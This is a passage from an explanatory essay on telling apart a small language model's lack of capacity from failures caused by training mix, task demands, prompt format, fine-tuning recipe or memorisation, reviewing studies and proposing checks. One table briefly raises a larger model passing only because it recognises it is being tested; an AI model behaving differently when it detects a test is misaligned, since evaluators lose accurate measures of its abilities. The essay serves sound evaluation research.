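Regression tasks in a one-layer network differ greatly from language modelling, so the researchers also trained OLMo models labelled 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The labels are approximate parameter counts (the "4M" model has 7.0 million parameters). The smallest model has 8 layers, while the others have 16.

The researchers mixed two invented tasks into the training text. They chose 100 random words and gave each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two words and had to produce a third word showing whether the first number was smaller than the second. In the modular addition task, it had to produce the word for the sum of the two numbers, starting again from 0 after 99. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers kept half for testing. A model could pass only by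 working out the hidden order of the words, because the test pairs were not in its training text. The tasks appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 examples per batch of training text to one example every ten batches.

On the comparison task, the effect of model size depended on how often examples appeared in training. With 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of different sizes that had reached the same loss on ordinary text also had about the same loss on the task. Larger models reached a given loss sooner, but small models seemed to follow the same pattern. With one example per batch, the small models departed from this pattern one by one, starting with the smallest, and their task loss levelled off while the larger models kept improving. On modular addition, which was harder, only the larger models learned the rule, and they did so only when the examples were fairly frequent.

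A small model's failure on the same task can look like undertraining or like a data-mix failure, depending on how often examples of the task appear in the training data. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argue that an ability appears when a model's pretraining loss falls below a certain value, whether more parameters or more data lowered it. That fits the results for frequent examples well, but with rare examples, larger models did better on the task than smaller ones with the same loss on ordinary text.

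The timing of the examples also affected the models' final loss on the task, which was higher when the researchers injected 100 examples every 100 batches than when they injected one in every batch.

Huang and colleagues looked for interference directly by examining the updates to the first-layer neurons that mattered most for the comparison task. They compared the direction of each update with the direction that would most improve the task, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In batches that contained the task, the average was 0.08 for the 1B model and 0.04 for the 300M model. In the 20M model it varied widely from batch to batch. They then isolated the part of the update that came from ordinary text. Its similarity to the task direction averaged 0.00008 in the 1B model, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.10 in the 20M model, with a standard deviation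 of 0.09.

These measurements fit the overwriting account but are weaker evidence for it than the timing experiments. The positive similarity means that ordinary text pushed the 20M model slightly towards the task on average. The case for interference therefore depends on the variation in that push, which could drown out a weak signal. The comparison also covers only three model sizes and one task.

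### Too small for the task or for the mix

For the toy problem, Huang and colleagues chose only tasks that the small networks could learn when trained on each one alone, to show that a model can fail without a representational limit. The narrow networks failed to learn the rare tasks because of competition from the other tasks in the mix.

Size is still part of the cause, because a wider network trained on the same mix would have had room for this task and everything else. But a model can be too small to learn the task alongside the rest of the mix without being too small for the task itself. In that case, a developer can include more examples of the task, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be more efficient than building a larger model. They do not offer their account as a complete explanation of why size helps, and they did not test models trained for much longer than is efficient for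 their size, as many small released models are.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found the same kind of competition when models learn facts. They trained Pythia models on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies. When biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mix, models with 70 million parameters remembered almost none of them. Above 30%, accuracy rose steadily. When the share was fixed, accuracy stayed near zero in small models but climbed quickly past 60% above a certain size, which was smaller when biographies made up more of the mix. A researcher who measured this threshold without knowing the mix would have mistaken it for a property of the task.

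To test whether the 70M model just needed more training, Gu and colleagues extended one run, in which biographies made up 20% of the data, to 512 billion tokens, 16 times the original length. The model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still remembered almost none. As the share of biographies fell, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially. At the extremes, undertraining is therefore hard to distinguish from a failure caused by the data mix, since a model that would need a million times more training will fail in practice either way.

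One remedy was to delete some of the biographies at random. Each remaining person then appeared more often, and the models memorized significantly more biographies in total. Adding parameters would also have helped, but the models improved without them.

Models that had to calculate the slope of a line between two points also went from failure to success as the share of such examples rose, so the pattern was not limited to memorised facts. In their 2022 survey, Wei and colleagues had already cited work in which models learned a grammatical rule once examples of it became frequent enough, with model size and compute held constant.

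Few people who run a behavioural test can retrain a model on a different mix of training data, and many developers do not publish the mix they used. Without that evidence, a researcher can say only that the small model did not show the skill after the training it had.

### Making the language simpler

If competition within the mix holds small models back, giving them less to learn should help. Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, tried this by limiting the vocabulary of the training text. They took about 21,000 words from transcripts of adults talking to children and kept only passages from a large text collection that consisted almost entirely of these words. They trained 36 models with 1 million to 165 million parameters on this text and filtered eight standard tests the same way.

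One study's main result is that small models trained on simplified text matched models six times larger. This result rests on one model of 165 million parameters, trained on 22 billion tokens. On the filtered tests, where chance was 0.45, it averaged 0.64, while Pythia 1B, which had trained on much more text, averaged 0.62. On the original tests, the small model scored only 0.56, compared with 0.61 for Pythia 1B.

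The small model averaged higher than Pythia 1B only because of the filtered version of RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another. The small model scored 0.79 on that test and Pythia 1B scored 0.50. All eight models' scores on it (0.50, 0.57, 0.64, 0.71 or 0.79) are what 14 questions would produce, so the whole lead may depend on four answers. The small model was clearly worse at grammar and at school science questions. OPT 1.3B, from another model family, had a higher overall average than the small model, at 0.67.

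Not every ability appeared at the smaller size. Larger models can often use worked examples in a prompt, but the 165M model's average on seven of the tests fell from 0.62 with no examples to 0.54 with four. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that this ability may need a larger model even when the language is simplified. The study is modest evidence that a small model can do more when its task is narrower, but it does not show that simpler text can replace size in general.

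Filtering by vocabulary removes whole topics as well as difficult words. To separate wording from subject matter, a later experiment by Velasco and Roque (2025), *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, used a language model to rewrite two billion tokens of educational web pages in shorter sentences and simpler words, keeping the content roughly the same. They then trained models with 28 million to 500 million parameters on either the original or the simplified text.

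Reducing model size hurt prediction less on the simplified text than on the original, but this advantage hardly carried over to other tasks. After further training on seven language tests, the average scores of models trained on the two versions differed by less than one point at every size. Without that further training, the models trained on simplified text did slightly better on one set of grammar tests and often worse on tests of knowledge. On easy science questions, for example, the 58M model scored 33.6% when trained on simplified text and 39.1% when trained on the original. Velasco and Roque trained only one model for each combination of size and text, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

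Together, the two studies suggest that a small model gains more from having fewer things to learn than from training on the same content in simpler words. That would fit the competition account, but the studies used different tests, and no one has compared the two kinds of simplification directly. In *Readability ≠ Learnability*, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) also question whether readability explains what small models learn from simple text, and call for more precision about which properties of the text matter.

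The order of the training text may also matter. In Roque and Velasco (2025), *Beyond Repetition*, adding simplified versions of a text worked better than repeating the original. Smaller models did best when the simplified text came first, and larger models did best when simplified and original text alternated. If that holds more widely, training every size of model on the same text in the same order does not give each size an equal chance to learn.

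## Retesting the small model before blaming its capacity

Anyone who can run a small model can retest it to see whether it learned the skill but the screen failed to show it. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort. The researcher reads the replies, runs a positive control, makes the test less demanding, adds examples to the prompt and, if the model still fails, trains it briefly on the task. The larger model should go through the same checks, because a change that helps both models equally does not explain the difference between them.

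### Reading the replies

Several kinds of failure can produce the same failing score. A screen that scores only the first word should still save the rest of each reply, because the rest often shows what went wrong. This table sorts invented replies to a contradictory note by the stage at which the model failed.

| Stage | Reply | Likely source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Format | "Tuesday and Thursday can't both be right." | The scoring rule, since the reply is correct |
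| Comprehension | "The note is about a meeting." | The model did not take up the question |
| Refusal | "I can't comment on private messages." | Post-training |
| Incoherence | One phrase, repeated up to the output limit | The chat template, the sampling settings or a damaged file |
| Wrong answer | "No, all the details agree." | Possibly the ability itself |

Only the wrong answers are evidence that the model cannot find contradictions. If most of the failures come from the other four stages, the researcher should fix the test and run it again. Finding no format failures in sixty replies puts their true rate below about 5%, by the rule of three. Researchers should interpret large models' replies the same way, since Qwen2.5-32B also gives refusals on the introspection test.

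A model that gives a wrong answer may still have done part of the task correctly. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid version and an impossible one that differed in a single value or assumption, and every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model stated the flaw, answered a corrected problem and still reported "solved". Anyone who read only the status would have concluded that the model had missed the flaw. Another model, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, ran a check that exposed the flaw on 14 of its 30 impossible problems but drew the wrong conclusion from the result.

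Two AI coders sorted 232 such failures without seeing which model had written each reply. Their agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, Yang and Wang chose the categories after seeing where the coders disagreed, and no person checked the labels. A better method is to write the categories first, hide the model's size from the coder and check a sample by hand.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes how models fail when a prompt sets more and more conditions at once. They skip some conditions, mix up which belongs with which, or carry on with plausible text that no longer answers the task. If the small model's replies show these failures, a prompt with fewer instructions is an obvious next test.

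### Running a positive control

A positive control is an item or condition that should succeed if the test works. For the contradiction screen, the researcher could keep the notes and the yes-or-no format but ask "Does this note mention a meeting?", selecting the notes so that "no" is correct for half of them. If the small model answers "yes" to nearly all of these, the result shows only a tendency to answer "yes". If it passes, it can read the notes and use both answers.

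A closer control is to ask the model which day appears in each of the two conflicting sentences. If it gets both days right but still misses the contradiction, it can read the relevant facts but fails either to compare them correctly or to report the result.

Yang and Wang used ordinary, solvable problems for this purpose. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7. Weakness at mechanics therefore cannot explain why Opus 4.8 accepted so many impossible problems. The valid versions also showed that when the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems, those rejections were not evidence that it could detect flaws. It rejected 14 valid problems too, each time citing only the difficulty of calculating by hand.

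A control can also catch faults in the software. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) tested 19 models on 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences, with one sentence in each pair following the standard language and the other breaking it in one place. Three 12B models at first returned "not a number" for every probability because their activations were too large for the 16-bit format. A program that simply recorded scores would have marked every answer wrong, making it look as if larger models lose the ability. The researchers switched to a 32-bit format. Their test also included control items on subject-verb agreement, on which the 19 models averaged 95%, so a score near zero on those items would have revealed the fault.

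If the model fails the control, the screen can't yet show whether it has the ability. Passing the control rules out a general fault in the format or software, but the real items may still require something that the control does not.

### Calculating the demand gap

Task demands are difficulties that a test adds to the ability under study, such as interpreting a question or writing the answer in a set form. To measure their effect, a researcher runs a high-demand and a low-demand version of the same test and calculates the demand gap between them, often in log odds:

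gap = ln(p_low / (1 − p_low)) − ln(p_high / (1 − p_high))

Suppose a small model scores 60% on the low-demand version and 20% on the high-demand one. Its gap in log-odds is 0.405 − (−1.386), or 1.79. A large model scores 85% and 70%, so its gap is 1.735 − 0.847, or 0.89. The small model's gap is twice as large, as one would expect if the demands of the test were hiding some of its ability.

Guessing can produce exactly the same numbers. Suppose the high-demand version asks the model to write the answer and the low-demand version offers it two options. A model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest will choose correctly 20% + ½ × 80% = 60% of the time. A model that knows 70% will choose correctly 85% of the time. Both gaps then come from guessing, and the small model has no hidden ability at all. If k is the share of answers a model knows, guessing between two options creates a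 gap of

ln(1 + 1/k)

which shrinks as k grows. A demand gap that falls with size is therefore weak evidence when only one version of the test allows lucky guesses. The researcher can give both versions the same number of options or correct the low-demand score for guessing:

corrected score = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

where m is the number of options. This turns 60% into 20% and 85% into 70%, and both gaps disappear.

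### The four tasks in Hu and Frank's study

The main evidence that demand gaps shrink with size comes from Hu and Frank, who tested 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Five were Pythia models, three Llama-2, two OLMo, two Gemma and one Mistral. Two tasks compared production, where the model writes an answer, with forced choice, where the researchers check which of several given answers the model assigns the highest probability. The other two compared asking the model a question about language with measuring its probabilities directly.

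In the analogy task, the model had to complete a grid of digits that followed a pattern. The reflective puzzles had a tempting wrong answer, as in the coat-and-chair problem. For word prediction, Hu and Frank either asked the model which word was most likely to come next in a passage or measured the probability of the correct word directly. They tested grammar in the same two ways.

They then tested whether the effect of the method depended on model size, allowing for differences between families.

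| Task | High-demand version | Low-demand version | Interaction of size and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | Write the missing digits | Choose from listed answers | z = 2.63, p = 0.009 |
| Reflective puzzles | Write the answer | Choose the right or the tempting answer | Not significant |
| Grammaticality | Answer a question about two sentences | Compare their probabilities | z = 2.00, p = 0.046 |
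| Word prediction | Answer a question about the next word | Measure the word's probability | t = 7.65, p = 0.005 |

The word-prediction result is the most convincing because it doesn't involve guessing between options. The grammaticality result is borderline and would fail a strict correction for four tests, which requires p below 0.0125. The two versions of the analogy test differ in the chance of guessing correctly as well as in their demands, so guessing may explain some of the gap. The reflective puzzles are an awkward test of the idea because the larger models favoured the tempting answer, which kept scores from rising with size even on the low-demand version.

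In the Pythia family, the gap stayed roughly the same across sizes on the analogies, the puzzles and the grammar task. Hu and Frank suggest that these models behaved differently because they had trained on much less text. The scoring may also have hidden what the models knew about grammar. The researchers asked each grammar question twice, with the sentences in both orders, and averaged the results, so a model that always preferred the answer "1" would score exactly 50%, whatever it knew.

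Training produced a similar pattern with size held constant. Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B on analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training. Both abilities appeared earlier on the low-demand versions of the tests, and the interaction between training time and evaluation method was significant for each (z = 2.64 and t = 24.41). A larger demand gap in a small model can therefore reflect less effective training, so the gap is not a measure of size.

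### The same gap in instruction-tuned models

Instruction-tuned models cope better with questions, but the small ones still have trouble. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested grammar in 21 base and instruction-tuned models from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, using eight prompts. Models below 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared sentence probabilities than when they asked the models directly, while models of 70 billion or more showed the reverse. The interaction between size and method was significant (p < 0.0001).

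*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 instruction-tuned models, with 0.6 billion to 35 billion parameters, on how stress changes meaning, as in "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" and "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY". Each of the 282 sentence pairs came with a context that suited only one of the two sentences. Every model, including the smallest, scored above chance when measured by probability. The small models did much worse when Pasternak asked them which sentence was better, or whether a single sentence was acceptable. If he had only asked questions, he would have had little reason to think that the small models had learned anything about stress.

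Babarytskyi and colleagues show how an answer format can create an apparent size effect. They asked the model about each pair of sentences twice, swapping the labels A and B, and counted how often it chose the same sentence both times.

| Model | Accuracy by probability | Same sentence chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 61% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 64% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65% | 66% |

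A model that picked letters at random would choose the same sentence about half the time. The 1.5B model's 0% means it gave the same letter whichever sentence that letter stood for. From 1.5B to 7B, the probability scores barely changed, but the models became far more likely to choose by sentence rather than by letter. The 7B model ran in a 4-bit format, so a difference of a point or two means little. Tuning mattered as well as size, since no base model reached 20%, even at 12B.

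A model's preference for one letter can hide its knowledge, but averaging the margin over both positions of the correct sentence can reveal it. Suppose the preference adds 3 to the log-probability of A relative to B, and the knowledge adds 1 in favour of the correct sentence. When the correct sentence is A, the margin in its favour is 3 + 1 = 4. When it is B, the margin is −3 + 1 = −2. The model answers A both times, but the average margin is +1, in favour of the correct sentence.

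On this averaged score, the 12B base version of Gemma 3 was right 85% of the time, although it chose the same sentence in both orders on only 19% of pairs. Some knowledge of the grammar explains this score better than a constant preference for one position, which would cancel out in the average. Babarytskyi and colleagues nonetheless dismiss the 85% as a product of the model's position preference.

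### When probability is the worse measure

Direct probabilities can be a harder test than a forced choice between two sentences. Three of the larger Gemma 4 models Pasternak tested did much better on the forced choice, and the 31B model reached 95.3%. He suspected that models rarely write capitals or bold type without a reason, which would make the probabilities of such sentences a noisy measure. To check, he replaced the usual markers with random symbols, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". The probability scores fell further than the forced-choice scores, and the number of cases in which forced choice was significantly better rose from five to twelve.

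*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) reports a less favourable result for probability. It tested whether models infer "The movie is not excellent" from "The movie is good". In both Flan-T5 and Qwen2, direct probability usually gave lower scores than questions did, and the Qwen2 scores showed no steady trend with size. One possible reason is that people seldom write the two sentences one after the other, even when the first implies the second. The high scores on questions are also doubtful. In the version with two options, the expected answer was always option 1, so a model that preferred "1" would have scored close to 100%.

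*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) raises the deeper objection that a difference in probability may reflect how common a sentence is, and that judging a sentence is a separate ability from distinguishing good ones from bad. Song and colleagues found only weak agreement between the two methods on individual items (about 0.25, where 1 is perfect), even though both gave high scores overall. A pass on the low-demand version therefore shows that the model is sensitive to the distinction, but not that it could report it.

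For the contradiction screen, the researcher could show the model each note beside its corrected copy, in both orders, and ask which one contradicts itself. Pasternak's models generally did better on such comparisons than on yes-or-no questions. She could also cut the note off just before it names the second day and compare the probabilities the model gives to "Tuesday" and "Thursday". But a model can favour "Tuesday" just by repeating a word from earlier in the note, so she should include notes in which the second sentence concerns a different event and repetition gives the wrong answer.

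Any new version of a test needs its own controls, because a change of wording can improve results on one kind of item and worsen them on another. Yang and Wang retested four models after replacing the possible status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the defect and the reason. Three models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

### Examples in the prompt

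The chat template is worth checking again before adding examples. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), the template alone raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score on a multiple-choice task with symbols from 33.5% to 80.5%, so a poor prompt can make a large model fail too. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) first tested all 41 of its models with the same prompt. Because that might have put the 21 instruction-tuned models at a disadvantage, the study also tested them with questions in their own templates. Running both versions separates the effect of the prompt from that of the model.

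Examples can then show what a good answer looks like. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) notes that examples make the expected answer format clear, while instructions may not. Examples are especially useful for base models. According to *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025), the scores of instruction-tuned models closely track those of base models given examples in the prompt.

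A pass with examples is stronger evidence than a pass after training because the model's weights have not changed, so it could already do the task at its present size with the right prompt. The examples should come from notes outside the test, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. Running the same examples with the answers shuffled is a useful comparison. If the score rises just as much, the examples probably conveyed the format. If it rises only with the correct answers, they helped the model identify the task. The test notes should also contain other kinds of contradiction, because a model that has seen six examples about days of the week may just look for two different days.

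Failure with examples in the prompt rules out much less. Examples can hurt a small model's performance, as they did with Muckatira and colleagues' 165M model, and a longer prompt gives the model more text to process. The researcher should try one or two examples as well as a longer set before moving on.

### What light training can show

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used it to find out how close a model was to passing a test. They worked with versions of OpenLLaMA with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at many points during training, and described accuracy on a task as

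accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, which falls as the model improves. E is the point of emergence, the loss below which accuracy starts to rise. B is the accuracy of a model that has not reached that point, and A sets how quickly accuracy rises beyond it. Fine-tuning increased E, so models with a higher loss succeeded, and more fine-tuning examples increased it further. A higher loss can come from less training as well as from fewer parameters. At the same loss, the three model sizes behaved alike.

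The researchers then described how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

They estimated k, α and C from the 3B models and reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. They used these values to predict when untuned models would start to succeed, then checked the prediction against the 7B and 13B models. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four tasks. They also left out the best 3B models to test how far ahead the method worked. On a broad multiple-choice exam and on school mathematics, it worked with models that had used about a quarter of the necessary training compute (4.3 and 3.9 times ahead, respectively). On everyday knowledge and grammar, it worked only 1.9 and 2.3 times ahead.

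Snell and colleagues also tried the method on a hard programming test that every Llama-2 model failed. They predicted that the family would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, within a range of 250 to 500 billion, but no Llama-2 model that large existed to test the prediction.

The study leaves open whether fine-tuning reveals a skill the small model already had or speeds up the learning of a new one. On the multiple-choice exam, neither adding five examples to the prompt nor training a short prefix to it moved the point of emergence. Training a very small addition to the weights, known as a rank-1 LoRA, moved it about as far as training the whole model did. The small size of that addition is compatible with a skill the model nearly had, but it does not rule out new learning.

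Fine-tuning can also raise a score simply by teaching the model which answers are common. Snell and colleagues found that it slightly raised even the weakest models' scores, probably for this reason. On the mathematics test, always giving the most common training answer scores 2.6%. The training set for the contradiction screen therefore needs equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, and the researcher should still subtract false alarms from hits.

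More extensive training can teach a model things it didn't know. In the study by Babarytskyi and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B scored 25% on the form of a name that Ukrainian uses to address someone, while MamayLM, a version with further training on Ukrainian text, scored 51%. Across all the grammar items, MamayLM scored 87%, ahead of the ordinary Gemma 3 12B at 80%. A 4B model can therefore outscore a 12B model on these items, but the improvement doesn't show what the original 4B model knew.

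Two comparisons help to separate skills the model already had from skills it learned in fine-tuning. The first is to fine-tune a copy of the small model on a different yes-or-no question about similar notes, such as whether they mention a meeting. If this copy then passes the contradiction screen, it mainly needed training on the format. The second is to run the contradiction training on an early checkpoint that shows no sign of the skill. If the checkpoint improves as much as the finished model, the examples probably taught the skill.

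### Training that helps only the larger model

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports the opposite pattern from Snell and colleagues. The researchers fine-tuned instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on just 29 examples of reasoning written by DeepSeek R1. The 32B model recovered much of the reasoning performance usually gained through expensive reinforcement learning. The 1.5B and 7B models gained little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out data improved.

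The paper suggests that the larger model may already have had part of the reasoning ability. A rank-1 LoRA also produced large gains at 32B with only 0.03% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning, so having more parameters to train does not explain the 32B model's success. This is reasonable evidence about the 32B model but weaker evidence about the small ones, which may have failed because of the training recipe.

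Long reasoning works better for a model that rarely makes mistakes. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets all 50 steps of a solution right 61% of the time. At 95% per step, this falls to 8%, but a 10-step solution would still succeed 60% of the time. A small model that learns to imitate long solutions could therefore get worse at problems it can solve in fewer steps.

Twenty-nine examples may also be too few, since Snell and colleagues often needed a few hundred to see an effect in their weaker models. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) found that, with the same training data, larger models need fewer trained parameters to improve at mathematics. It theorises that a model already has the knowledge and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. If so, the same small amount of training affects a small model less than a large one, and it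 is not a fair comparison to train both equally.

The type of training data matters too. In *Scale or Reason*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) compared training on written reasoning with ordinary instruction tuning. Training on reasoning gave the best accuracy for its compute only on open-ended tasks, and only in models with at least 7 billion parameters. For a 1.5B model, short worked answers may be a better choice than long reasoning traces.

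Researchers should try several training recipes on a small model before attributing its failure to its size. They should vary the learning rate, the number of examples and the length of the solutions, and choose the best settings using items that are not in the test. Lourie and colleagues showed that good settings can be harder to find for small models. Researchers should run the same search for the larger model, or the comparison will favour the small one.

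### Which claim the checks support

Every extra check is another chance of a lucky pass, so the researcher should repeat any pass on new items before relying on it.

This table applies when the small model failed the original screen and the larger one passed. The third and later rows apply only if the small model also gave readable replies and passed the positive control.

| Result of the checks on the small model | Strongest claim they permit |
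|---|---|
| Most failures are format errors, refusals or incoherent replies | The screen has not yet tested the ability |
| The positive control fails | The test does not work on this model |
| The low-demand version succeeds after a correction for guessing | The model is sensitive to the distinction, and the demands of the original test hid this |
| The low-demand version fails, but correct examples in the prompt help and shuffled ones do not | The model can do the task with its present weights when the prompt shows how |
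| Training on the format alone is enough | The model probably had the skill and lacked practice with the format |
| Only training on the task itself succeeds | A model of this size can do the task, but it may have learned the skill during the check |
| The small and larger models gain about equally from every check | The changes made the test easier, but they do not explain the difference between the models |
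| One fine-tuning recipe fails and nobody has tried another | The model did not show the skill under these conditions |
| Every check fails, including several recipes suited to the small model, while the larger model passes | The failure is robust for this model and training history, and limited capacity, in one of its several senses, is a plausible explanation |

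## Checking that the larger model passed for the right reason

A small model's failure is weak evidence about capacity if the larger model passed without using the ability under test. The larger model may have memorised the items, recognised that it was taking a test, or worked out the wanted answer from the wording, or it may be better at answering "yes" in the required form. All of these can improve with size, so any of them can produce a difference in scores between the models that is unrelated to the ability.

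| How the larger model may have passed | Check | Result that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| It remembers the items | Write new items of the same kind and difficulty | Its lead over the small model shrinks on the new items |
| It remembers the items | Search the training text, where the developer has published it | It leads only on items that appear there |
| It remembers the type of item | Change a detail that reverses the right answer | It gives the old answer |
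| It recognises a test | Put the same items inside an ordinary request | It passes only when the prompt looks like a test |
| It infers the wanted answer | Ask in neutral words, then ask the opposite question | It passes with one wording and fails with the other |
| It answers "yes" more fluently | Include trials with nothing to detect | It answers "yes" to those as well |

The small model should take every new version too, in case a change just makes the test harder for both models.

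### How memory grows with size

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) measured memory directly by training models on sequences with no statistical structure, which a model can learn only by memorising. The amount memorised rose roughly in proportion to parameter count in both 1-layer and 12-layer models, and larger models memorised faster. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, but cautions that such measurements can depend on dataset size.

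At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 0.5B model could store 1.8 billion bits. The 40 contradictory notes, at 500 characters each and 8 bits per character, would take up 160,000 bits. Even a very small model therefore has room for the whole screen, but it has to use the same capacity for the rest of its training data. A larger model can store rarer text, so it is more likely to have memorised a test that appeared on only a few web pages.

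Recall also follows size closely in released models. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, measured how often models correctly predicted the next word in famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Combining results from many texts gave size estimates for 19 open-weight models with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. Larger models also predict unseen text better, so some of this fit reflects better prediction in general. Nikolić tried to remove that part by subtracting each model's accuracy on obscure texts, but the final estimates use scores both with and without the subtraction, so the 0.95 does not measure memory alone.

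Testing both models on new items shows how much of the larger model's lead could come from memory. Suppose the larger model scores 90% on published items and 60% on new ones, while the small model scores 45% and 43%. The lead falls from 45 points to 17. Memory is a likely reason for the 28-point drop if people find the two sets equally hard and the small model scores well above the guessing rate on both. If the small model were only guessing, harder new items would lower only the larger model's score, and the lead would shrink even if memory played no part.

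Olmo 3's training data is public, so a researcher can search it for the test items. A match shows that the model could have memorised an item, but not that it did, and a search for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations. The researcher can learn more by comparing the two models separately on the items the search found and on those it did not.

### A psychological test that newer and larger models passed

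The best-known dispute about this kind of success concerns theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know and believe. Psychologists often test it in children with false-belief tasks. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and Sam reads the label without looking inside. A child who understands that Sam can be wrong will say that Sam expects chocolate.

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 such tasks to a series of models. Those published before 2020 solved almost none. Three successive versions of GPT-3 (davinci-001, davinci-002 and davinci-003) solved 40%, 70% and 90%, and GPT-4 solved 95%. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new stories for the study, so the models could not have memorised the exact items.

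The rise from 40% to 90% was not an effect of size, because all three davinci models have about 175 billion parameters by an outside estimate. OpenAI had changed the training between versions. Any evidence for an effect of size has to come from the smaller models. In Kosinski's later and stricter version of the test, models of up to 6.7 billion parameters solved none of the tasks, but they were also older than the models that succeeded.

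Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered details in two of the tasks so that the correct answer changed. One was the popcorn story. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) usually still gave the answer that was correct for the original story.

| Change to the story | Probability of the old answer |
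|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her what is in the bag | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The containers for the cat are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, and John looks around the room | 97% |
| Mark phones John to tell him that he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

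These figures come from one form of question, and the model did better on some others. When the story about the transparent bag ended with "She loves eating", the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 58% and "chocolate" 36%. In an earlier version of the paper, an accidental double space had reversed that result. Altered items therefore need a comparison set with irrelevant changes, such as new names or spacing, to show how much these alone shift the answers.

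Ullman argues that a few such failures should outweigh a high average. A program that gets 100 products like 5 × 5 right but fails on 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply, even though its score is above 99%. Kosinski replies in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023) that eight stories based on two tasks cannot show how often a model fails, and that a model might fail on a transparent bag because it does not understand transparency. The second point is reasonable for the bag, but it cannot explain the failure on the phone-call story, which states in words where the cat will be.

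Kosinski also revised the test. He gave each task three control stories in which the character's belief is true, for instance because Sam looks inside the bag, and added a version of each of the four stories with the contents and label (or the two locations) swapped. Each story had two questions, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve the task. Davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski corrected the original items, and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 75% after both changes. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), reports the same final scores.

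The drop to 20% is weak evidence that davinci-003 had been assuming that characters are always wrong, because solving a task took four correct answers without the controls and 16 with them. If the controls were no harder than the other stories and errors were independent, a model that solved 60% of tasks before would solve 0.6⁴, or 13%, afterwards, slightly less than the actual score. The gap between 20% and 75% is also much smaller when measured by individual questions. On the same assumptions, those scores correspond to answering 90% and 98% of questions correctly. Accuracy on the control stories alone would be a much better test of the shortcut.

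In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask for tests of other explanations, such as learned associations between words, and point to methods researchers developed for animals. Kosinski's controls make simple shortcuts less likely, and Ullman's results show that davinci-003 did not apply the idea of belief reliably, but neither paper isolates the effect of model size.

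### Altered items on newer models

Ullman's alterations have been public since 2023, so a newer model may have been trained on them. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn therefore wrote new stories based on seven of the eight alterations. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which reasoned before answering, and also ran Claude with its reasoning switched off.

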